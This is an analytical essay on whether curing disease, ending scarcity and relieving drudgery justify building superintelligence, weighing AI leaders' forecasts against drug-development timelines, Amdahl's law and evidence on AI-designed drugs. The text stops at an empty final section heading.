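# Curing disease, ending scarcity and relieving drudgery as reasons to build superintelligence

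## The three arguments and who makes them

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, are trying to build one or something close to it. Their leaders usually give the public some mix of three reasons: to cure disease, to end material scarcity so that nobody goes short of food, energy, housing or other goods, and to relieve people of drudgery. Drudgery here means work, paid or unpaid, that the person doing it would gladly give up if its results and income remained.

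### What the terms mean

The definition of superintelligence has changed little in two decades. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things no single person could, but it does not qualify either because it is not integrated enough to count as one mind, and, as Bostrom points out, you cannot have a conversation with it.

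Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also describes AGI as matching human ability and superintelligence as far exceeding it. Less powerful AI is any AI short of superintelligence, including AGI, today's general models, and systems built for one field, such as AlphaFold, which DeepMind used to predict the shape of every protein in the human body.

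General AI models are very widely used in late 2026. Google's Gemini app alone has more than 950 million monthly users, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. No company has announced a superintelligence, but the people building these systems expect large advances soon. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told his staff in August that he thinks AGI is close (Fortune, 2026). Altman and Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers.

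### Bostrom's list

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out most of the promise in a few pages, long before there was a product to sell. His reasoning is short. A superintelligence would be better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so its arrival would speed up every other technology. He then listed what it would probably develop:

- very powerful computers
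- weapons good enough to disarm a nuclear power safely
- space travel, with probes that copy themselves as they spread between the stars
- an end to ageing and disease
- fine control over human mood, emotion and motivation
- uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same mind on a computer
- revival of people who had themselves frozen at death
- fully realistic virtual reality

In discussing whether to speed up or hold back the development of superintelligence, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. It could also halt ageing and help people live lives of play, friendship and personal growth. He does not mention drudgery by name, but the life he describes seems free of it.

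The promise came with conditions. The machine would need philanthropic goals, and Bostrom thought its makers might fail to supply them, either by building it to serve themselves or by making a mistake in its design. In the second case it might cover the Earth in paperclip factories, or bring about a world that looks desirable and has lost something essential for good. He still concluded that the overall risk would be smallest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. Part of his reason was that it could help against other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. (He came back to the question of timing in 2026.)

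### Amodei's essay

The fullest account of the benefits by the head of an AI company is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He asks what the world might look like five to ten years after what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, if everything goes right.

He defines "powerful AI" carefully, partly because he dislikes the term "AGI". Powerful AI, as he defines it, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots. Millions of copies, each running at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, can work separately or together.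 He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The AI Amodei describes is certainly more than an AGI, but it is less clear whether it meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Bostrom required it to far exceed the best humans, including in wisdom and social skill, while Amodei requires only that it be "smarter" and names mostly technical fields. So Amodei's account, the best worked-out one of what superintelligence would do for people, may describe something short of superintelligence.

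Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps only where something else is not holding the work up, just as hiring another pilot does little for an air force with no spare planes. The likely obstacles he names are the speed at which cells and animals grow, data that nobody has collected, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to slow a powerful AI a good deal at first, and expects it to find ways around many of them later. He then goes through five areas with these limits in mind.

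- Biology and physical health. Powerful AI might fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.
- Neuroscience and mental health. He guesses that it could cure most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and that healthy people could come to think and feel better as well.
- Economic development and poverty. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within five to ten years.
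- Peace and governance. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace by its nature, and says that people will have to fight for that result.
- Work and meaning. Here he asks what people will live on, and what they will live for, once AI does everything.

He acknowledges that he becomes less confident as he moves from medicine to society. He is bold about health but less sure about poverty, because economies are full of human constraints such as corruption and weak institutions. He writes only briefly about work, which he attributes to "a lack of clear answers". He thinks people will stay employable for some time, even a little past the arrival of powerful AI, but that in the long run AI will become so good and so cheap that the present economic arrangement stops making sense. He thinks a universal basic income might then be a small part of the solution, but he does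 not know what the rest would be.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* hardly counts relief from drudgery as a benefit of AI, and presents the end of human labour as a problem that the benefits bring with them. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, names the same five areas as the first, which it describes as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

### The other company leaders

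Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made all three arguments in one sentence of a blog post quoted by PC Gamer. He foresaw astonishing economic growth and imagined a world where "we cure all diseases" and have much more time with our families. More recently, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, which spared people some of the work of hauling water and washing clothes by hand. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* looks forward to "widely-distributed abundance" but acknowledges that the economic transition may be very difficult.

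Hassabis puts health first. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and said he would give more time to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same owner. The blog post *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes his message to staff, in which he calls better human health the "No.1 application of AI" and says it is time for the technology to prove its value. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on an interview for *Fortune*, writes that Hassabis also described an end to scarcity, a future of "radical abundance".

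Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, is the most direct about work. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years.

Mark Zuckerberg set out his view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner. He also promises abundance that everyone can share, and a personal agent that will "free up time for the things you enjoy". But he says the main contribution of superintelligence will be invention rather than automation, and he predicts that employment will rise over time.

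Suleyman wants superintelligence to provide expert medical care everywhere, cheap and plentiful clean energy before 2040, and an AI companion to take on some of the "everyday mental load". He favors a limited superintelligence, mostly confined to particular fields.

These men more or less agree about disease but disagree about work. Musk looks forward to a world where nobody has to work, Zuckerberg expects more jobs, Altman and Pachocki want people to keep setting the direction, and Amodei worries about how anyone will earn a living. The phrase "relief from drudgery" covers all of these positions only because it is vague about how much work would disappear and who would decide.

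### Superintelligence as a remedy

Each of the three arguments appeals to a material need, meaning a lack of health, goods or free time that harms a person whatever else they want from life. Much of their force comes from this, because an advocate who starts from need can avoid the dispute about what a good life is. People who disagree about religion and politics would nearly all agree that a child with leukaemia is badly off. Amodei relies on this agreement when he remarks how easy it is to argue that children shouldn't die of preventable disease.

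It also means that each argument presents superintelligence as a remedy, whose value depends on something being wrong and on there being no safer treatment that works as well. The same writers hope for other things too. Amodei looks forward to people choosing their own weight and appearance, Zuckerberg to everyone having "invention superpowers", and Bostrom to perfect virtual reality. A person can want these things very much without being harmed, in the sense above, by going without them. They may be good reasons to build a superintelligence, but they are separate reasons, and sympathy for the sick does not support them.

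### Benefits named more often than explained

Supporters of the technology have complained that its benefits remain vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) calls the public obsession with AI's risks unhealthy, but it also describes the benefits as "almost invariably ill-defined" and gives "curing disease" as a standard example. It asks how anyone expects to bring these benefits about and why the public should bear the risks, and concludes that the answers are too often platitudes. It credits Amodei's essay as an attempt to fill the gap.

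Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* noted that an earlier 616-word memo by Zuckerberg never defined superintelligence or explained what it might help people accomplish. His 2026 manifesto is much longer and does give examples, but several of the most concrete are domestic. In one, his agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients, which does not require superintelligence.

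Some of the vagueness may have been deliberate. Amodei explained in 2024 that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits because AI companies that praise them can sound like propagandists. In a post on X on 15 August 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces in part, he wrote that saying AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that "we haven't yet ...", and that only actually curing cancer would win people over. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he also spoke of "early glimmers" in biology and medicine, and said he would make no empty promises in the meantime.

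The news outlet Transformer compared the admission with the record. Nearly all AI chief executives had talked of curing cancer. Altman had written in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to do it. By August 2026 the world's AI data centres drew an estimated thirty gigawatts, and no drug labelled "AI-discovered" had reached the market. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, who said "maybe" and presumably did not mean ten gigawatts shared among all the world's chatbots and video generators.

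The admission does not refute the arguments either. Amodei's forecast covered the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and in 2024 he thought 2026 was the earliest likely date for that, so the cures are not late on his own timetable. He has conceded only that the companies cannot yet point to a record of kept promises. For now, the case for superintelligence depends on the quality of the reasoning behind the forecasts.

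### The questions to settle

Anyone who wants to judge that reasoning has to answer roughly these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. What exactly does each argument claim, and which of its claims can evidence test?
2. Would a superintelligence cure disease, and how quickly, given that experiments and trials on living bodies take time?
3. Would it end scarcity, including the scarcity of things that people value because others lack them?
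4. Would it take away drudgery and leave people with an income?
5. Could less powerful AI do the same, or nearly the same, and if so how much sooner would superintelligence do it?
6. How do the three benefits compare in size, and in how well the evidence supports them?
7. Do they outweigh the chance of a catastrophe, and what does waiting cost the people who are ill or poor now?
8. If it worked, and nobody was in need any more, what would a superintelligence be for?
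9. Are there good reasons to build one that have nothing to do with need?

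## Breaking the arguments into testable claims

Each of the three arguments starts from something people lack and ends with a recommendation to build superintelligence. Reaching that recommendation requires five claims, and advocates seldom state them all.

1. The harm claim: going without health, goods or free time does people great harm.
2. The bottleneck claim: too little intelligence is what keeps the lack in place. A bottleneck is the step that limits how fast a whole process can go, however fast the other steps become.
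3. The necessity claim: nothing short of superintelligence would remove the lack about as soon.
4. The delivery claim: the benefit would reach the people who lack it.
5. The price claim: the gain is worth the risk.

The argument for building superintelligence to cure disease depends on five claims. The first is that disease does enough harm to make curing it urgent. The second is that better research would lead to cures. It would help little where a disease persists because nobody will pay for a vaccine that already exists. The third is that superintelligence has a counterfactual benefit, meaning that it would bring cures that would otherwise come later or not at all. If today's AI would find the same cure a year later, the benefit is only having it a year sooner. The fourth is that the cures would reach the poor patients whose suffering made the argument persuasive, not only those rich enough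 to afford them. The fifth is that the benefits justify the risk. Someone can accept the first four claims and still reject this one, as a patient may refuse an operation that would probably work because it might kill her.

So denying any one claim stops the argument, and doubting several weakens it quickly. Suppose a reader gives the bottleneck, necessity and delivery claims an 80% chance each and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The claims are probably not independent, so this is only an illustration, but an advocate who is fairly sure of each claim may still have only about an even chance of being right about all of them.

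Evidence can test those three claims, at least in principle. The harm and price claims also depend on values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts arguments in a similar way. It uses language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts, but left out about 40% of their definitions and value judgements. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Data could settle their disagreements about whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy. They also disagree about how much stability a society should give up to be better off on average, which is a value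 judgement that data can't settle.

### How much being smarter helps

Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The bottleneck claim is, in effect, that this return is high for curing disease, ending scarcity and relieving drudgery.

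Amodei suggests some signs that skill and ideas are what limit discovery. If the same few people keep making the big discoveries, skill probably matters more than luck or long experiments. If a discovery could have come years earlier, someone was missing an idea. His example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about this bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If cheap side projects beat large programmes, money was not the constraint. These are sensible tests, though Amodei applies them mostly to famous successes. A fair sample would include treatments that looked clever but failed in patients.

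Even where the return is high, a formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, limits what faster thinking can do:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes ten years and 40% of that time is spent thinking.

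| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 times faster | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| Infinitely fast | 6 years | 1.67 |

Even infinitely fast thinking would leave six years of growing cells, pouring concrete or waiting for signatures. Most of the time saved also comes from making thinking the first ten times faster. Going from ten to a hundred times faster saves only about four more months, which weakens the claim that superintelligence is necessary if a less powerful AI can provide the tenfold speedup.

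Amodei's forecast for biology fits 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, which is a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, faster thinking alone could deliver that only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time now, and it takes up much less in biology as he describes it, with its months of animal experiments. But he also expects AI to run many projects side by side and to learn more from each experiment. Running a hundred projects at once yields more discoveries a year without shortening any of them. This is why he can entertain a thousand years of progress in five to ten but doubts that anyone could get a hundred years' worth in one, since each chain of experiments takes a minimum amount of time.

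The law has affected his own company. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Human review then became the bottleneck. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

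### Where thinking is nearly all the work

Mathematics comes closest to a field where p is 100%, because a mathematician needs no cell cultures, volunteers or planning permission. If the bottleneck claim is true anywhere, it should be true in mathematics, and it was true there in the autumn of 2026.

In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Mukunda (2026) points out in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the work took 88 hours, on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. In October the company released hundreds of solutions to other open questions. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers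 are spread out. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and in about 2035 only days before the announcement.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to medicine or housing. The proof arrived as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The neuroscientist who writes as Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, thinks Lean matters a great deal here because it rejects false approaches, so an AI can try a vast number of them and build on whatever survives with complete confidence. Biologists have no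 such checker, their data are never fully reliable, and a shortage of proofs almost never holds them up. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit sooner because it depends much more on getting the mathematics right.

Human understanding is now a bottleneck even in mathematics. No human has read the whole proof, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof. The lack of insight may be a serious problem in mathematics, but it would matter less for a material need such as medicine, since patients took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

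Consent is harder to speed up. More intelligence cannot make an election happen sooner than a constitution allows, as Anthropic concedes, or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". A superintelligence would by definition have superb social skills, so it might well persuade people faster than any politician. But the more persuasive it was, the less people's agreement would show that they had made up their own minds.

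### Whether the returns run out

Mukunda concludes from the successes in mathematics that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep growing. People apply intelligence first where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting, so the remaining problems are those where it is less useful. Cancer is one of them, because living bodies take years to respond to an experiment.

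He offers the Manhattan Project as a test case. The laboratory at Los Alamos had many of the best physicists alive and accounted for 4% of the cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". This is good evidence that thinking was not enough, but the budget shares show little about how much the thinking mattered, since they don't measure how long each part of the work took or whether the project could have done without it.

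Mukunda's other main example is evidence both for and against his argument. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher achieves much less. But chips kept getting denser because companies kept hiring more researchers. That is what one would expect if research effort was a real constraint, and a company that can run millions of AI researchers could relieve that constraint again, for a while.

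Returns to intelligence can also rise. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate rewards. This is easiest to believe of contests, where a trader or general who is slightly better than the opponent may win everything. It is less convincing for work without an opponent, such as growing a cell culture that needs three weeks.

### A definition that settles the matter too easily

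The bottleneck claim is true by definition if "superintelligence" means a mind that can solve any problem. Such a mind could cure cancer, if a cure is possible, but this doesn't establish whether anyone could build one.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University (2025), distinguishes a maximally intelligent system, which might solve "any soluble problem", from the more limited systems that people might build. Nobody knows how to build the maximal one, and it might need so much computing and time that its answers would come too late. For a limited system, an advocate has to say which abilities it would have and which obstacle each would remove. The chapter finds very little of this in the literature. Promising more intelligence in general is not enough, because intelligence is not a single scale. A bat and a chimpanzee are each clever at what they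 need, and neither would gain much from the other's abilities.

The argument goes wrong when an advocate uses the maximal system to show that superintelligence would cure disease, and then the limited one to show that a company could build it soon. Bostrom's definition avoids this mistake because it compares the machine with people without specifying which problems it can solve. An AI could be far better than every living oncologist and still not cure pancreatic cancer within ten years.

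Some of the chapter is out of date. It doubted that systems based on language models could get much further, listed their strange failures, and said there was no good reason to think that fluency with language would bring scientific creativity. Claude is a language model, and mathematicians have called its proof of the Riemann hypothesis brilliantly creative. The chapter's remarks on coordination hold up better because they don't depend on how good the models are. Poverty and climate change persist partly because many parties pursue their own short-term interests and would have to be persuaded to act differently. A solution would have to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone, and it may not exist.

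### Routes that nobody can foresee

Defenders of superintelligence can reply that a human list of obstacles proves little, because a superior mind may get around them in ways no human has thought of. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei, Machines of Loving Grace* makes roughly this point, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid the obstacles Amodei lists. Amodei himself expects some detours, such as learning from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. Such detours shrink the part of the project that the formula holds fixed. If better planning made half the physical work in the ten-year example unnecessary, the project would take three years with infinitely fast thinking, instead of six.

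This is a fair answer to anyone who says that bottlenecks never move. It gives much weaker support to the bottleneck claim, because it includes no estimate of the time saved. An unforeseen route might save five years or nothing, and there may be unforeseen obstacles too. The Riemann hypothesis is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of what AI cannot do, but the forecasters misjudged how soon an AI could do the thinking, which didn't require anyone to shorten an experiment.

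Better evidence would come from cases where an AI has reduced the physical work. AlphaFold is one, because it predicts the shapes of proteins, and laboratories often needed months or years to determine a single shape. But it learned to do this from a public archive of more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment. AlphaFold is also far less powerful than a superintelligence, so it supports the bottleneck claim but somewhat weakens the necessity claim.

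Researchers could also test the reply directly. They could measure how much of the time in a typical drug project is spent on thinking, hand that thinking to an AI, and see whether the project finishes sooner than the formula allows. Or they could have the AI record its prediction for each animal experiment before anyone runs it. If the predictions were right often enough, laboratories could start skipping experiments.

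## Testing the claim about disease

The argument about disease has the most detailed defence of the three. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years is the version most worth testing, because he has worked as a biologist.

### How Amodei reaches his forecast

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack a cancer and put them back. He thinks the rate of discovery depends mainly on ingenuity, so many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Because most don't depend on one another, millions of AIs could pursue many at once. In his view, the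 rest of medicine mostly follows from these tools, so ten times the discoveries would mean roughly ten times the progress.

Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot improve it. Amodei thinks they misunderstand the powerful AI he is describing, which would be a "virtual biologist" that collects its own data and invents new ways to measure things.

Amodei allows for delays ranging from days or weeks for cell cultures to years for human trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show that it does more good than harm. Drugs that plainly work get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, for example. Amodei therefore assumes about one year for a good drug, with a few tries allowed.

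He expects results that include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most genetic disease, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thinks new cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95% or more. To show that this is not outlandish, he points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. But at that rate, a full century of progress would lower the death rate by 87%. A 95% fall would take 148 years, which is more progress than he forecasts.

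A bigger weakness is that new tools take years to become treatments. In 2012, scientists showed that CRISPR could edit genes, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. If AI had discovered CRISPR in 1990, patients would have benefited much sooner, but they would still have waited years after the discovery. Finding ten such tools a year would not by itself shorten that wait.

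### What he told investors

Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public on 10 November 2026 with a video. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

This goes further than his essay, because the decade in the video begins now rather than when powerful AI arrives. He also made exceptions in the essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that doctors might never reverse the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's. Anthropic's seven founders were more careful when they wrote to investors that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" these diseases.

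Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timetable impossible. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, collected the more scornful replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). In one, the virologist Angela Rasmussen joked about testing for every disease with a single drop of blood. Theranos promised such a test and its founder went to prison for fraud, but the comparison doesn't help anyone judge the forecast.

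Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, found the idea of AI conquering cancer within ten years appealing but unlikely, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026). He said that biology still has large gaps and that getting reliable evidence from randomised human trials remains the critical bottleneck. He expects steady, gradual gains.

Vas Narasimhan of Novartis is a more awkward critic for Anthropic, because he joined its board in April 2026. *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that he thinks AI could cut the time needed to develop a drug from twelve years to eight, but that achieving even this may take ten years. He also said that people understand only about 5% of how the body works, far less than they understand of language or code, so AI has much less to learn from, according to 新浪财经's *诺华驳斥AI行业“五至十年内攻克癌症”的乐观预期* (2026). Nobody can measure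 the missing 95%, so the figure is best read as "very little". Narasimhan has good reason to want Anthropic to do well, though, which makes his doubts more credible than a rival's.

### From target to approval

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target without doing too much harm elsewhere. If the molecule passes animal tests, the company tries it on people in three phases. The table divides Narasimhan's twelve years into steps. The times are illustrative round numbers, and real projects vary a lot.

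| Step | What happens | Rough time | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Biologists find something in the body to act on | 1 year | Thinking and measuring |
| Candidate | Chemists design, make and test molecules | 2 years | Thinking and measuring |
| Animal tests | Researchers look for harm and choose a dose | 1 year | Measuring and waiting |
| Phase I | A few dozen people take the drug, mainly to test safety | 1.5 years | Waiting |
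| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it works | 2.5 years | Waiting |
| Phase III | Hundreds or thousands take it or a comparison treatment | 3 years | Waiting |
| Review | Regulators check the evidence | 1 year | Thinking and waiting |

The seven years of human trials fit the usual estimates. OpenAI puts the average at nearly 7.5 years. Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research* cites an MIT study in which only 13.8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval in the United States. Many fail in Phase II, which is often the first real test of whether a drug's target matters in sick people. Companies have to recover the cost of these failures from the drugs that succeed, which helps explain why large companies spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, according to a Deloitte figure that 刘 (2026) quotes in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*.

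Suppose thinking takes three of the twelve years, counting the time people spend choosing targets, designing molecules, planning trials, and writing and reading reports. By the speed-up formula, thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 9.3 years, and infinitely fast thinking would cut it to nine. Narasimhan's figure of eight years is lower still, so he presumably expects AI to remove some of the measuring and waiting as well.

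A large speedup on one task can save little time overall. Anthropic's partner Enveda had Claude check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all eleven problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more possible ones. Human review time fell from more than twenty-five hours to under three, which is more than eight times faster but saves about a day.

Amodei allows one year per drug, so the nine years of measuring and waiting would have to shrink to less than one. His forecast therefore depends mostly on whether better drugs make trials that short.

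Human testing of a drug takes seven years on average, though the COVID vaccines took much less. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), an *MIT Technology Review* article called Amodei's timetable impossible because an algorithm can't skip those seven years. That is too strong, but at the usual pace a drug must enter human trials by about the end of 2028 to reach patients by late 2036. Anthropic expects the first trial of a drug from its own programmes in late 2028 at the earliest. Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November 2026, has yet to start one.

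### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can suddenly speed up progress in biology. Researchers had taken about fifty years to work out half of the human protein shapes that DeepMind released all at once in 2021. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle for his forecast.

Predicting protein structures suited AI unusually well. AlphaFold learned from a large public archive that kept its structures in a standard format. DeepMind knew exactly what the system should produce, a three-dimensional shape. Biologists could already check predictions against structures they had measured in the laboratory.

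Cancer lacks all of these. Transformer points out that there is no Cancer Data Bank, and that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases. The right output might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell. Checking the answer means treating people and seeing whether they live longer. Even collecting the data is hard, because measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills the cell. A biopsy shows the tumour at one moment, but researchers want to know how it changed and why it stopped responding to a drug.

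Alzheimer's research has a clearer goal, which is to stop people losing their memory and other abilities. But the disease develops over decades, scientists disagree about its cause, and they can't routinely take samples from a living person's brain. Amodei thinks better measuring tools would solve this kind of problem, and he may be right, but researchers would still have to follow patients for years with those tools.

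The gaps in biologists' knowledge start with single genes, well below the level of a disease. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that biologists can't reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. *E. coli* is the most closely studied microbe in the world, yet hundreds of its genes have no known function. Animals are even harder to predict. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest looked entirely normal.

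So an AI can't work out a cure just from what biologists have already written down. Amodei's virtual biologist is still possible, since it would collect the missing data, but it would spend its first years running experiments. McCarty, who wants biology to go faster as much as Amodei does, says that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in most projects, takes up to a week.

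The forecast is more believable for diseases caused by faults in a single gene, such as sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis, because researchers know where to intervene and can check quickly whether they have succeeded. It is less believable for heart disease and most cancers, which kill far more people and do not come from a single faulty gene.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Although no AI-discovered drug is on the market yet, the two strongest candidates have reached the last stages of testing.

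Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule. In a randomised phase II trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging because patients normally get worse, but each group had fewer than twenty people and the margins of error overlapped. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a phase III trial.

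Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill for which Takeda paid $4 billion, has better evidence but a weaker claim to be an AI drug. Its phase III trials covered nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). In June 2026 it beat Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). American regulators expect to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

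Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed depends on how loosely one uses the term. Its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations, with some help from machine learning. They also knew which protein to target, because Sotyktu acts on the same one. Computers helped them find a better molecule for that protein, which is valuable, but did not discover a new way to treat psoriasis.

Success rates in clinical trials are consistent with this, though the numbers are small. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase I, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate of 40 to 65%. Of ten that had finished phase II, four had succeeded, which is about normal. If this pattern holds, AI is already good at designing molecules that people can take safely, but no better than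 other methods at predicting which ones will treat disease.

Most of the newer work is too early to change this picture. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations. With Claude's help, Divergence Labs produced 35,000 candidate antibody designs in about a month, and BigHat Biosciences designed and tested 1,010 variants in about ten weeks. A molecule can bind its target several times more tightly and still not help the patient, and as 刘 observes, these results don't yet show that AI makes success in trials more likely.

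The most striking case is Mithril Medicine, which Anthropic bought in October. Its founder, the only full-time employee, used Claude to manage contracts, shipments and experiments at eleven outside laboratories, and took a treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy from an idea to promising results in mice in under eighteen months. AI made the early steps cheap enough for one person to attempt, which could matter a great deal for diseases that large companies ignore.

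### The case that intelligence is not the constraint

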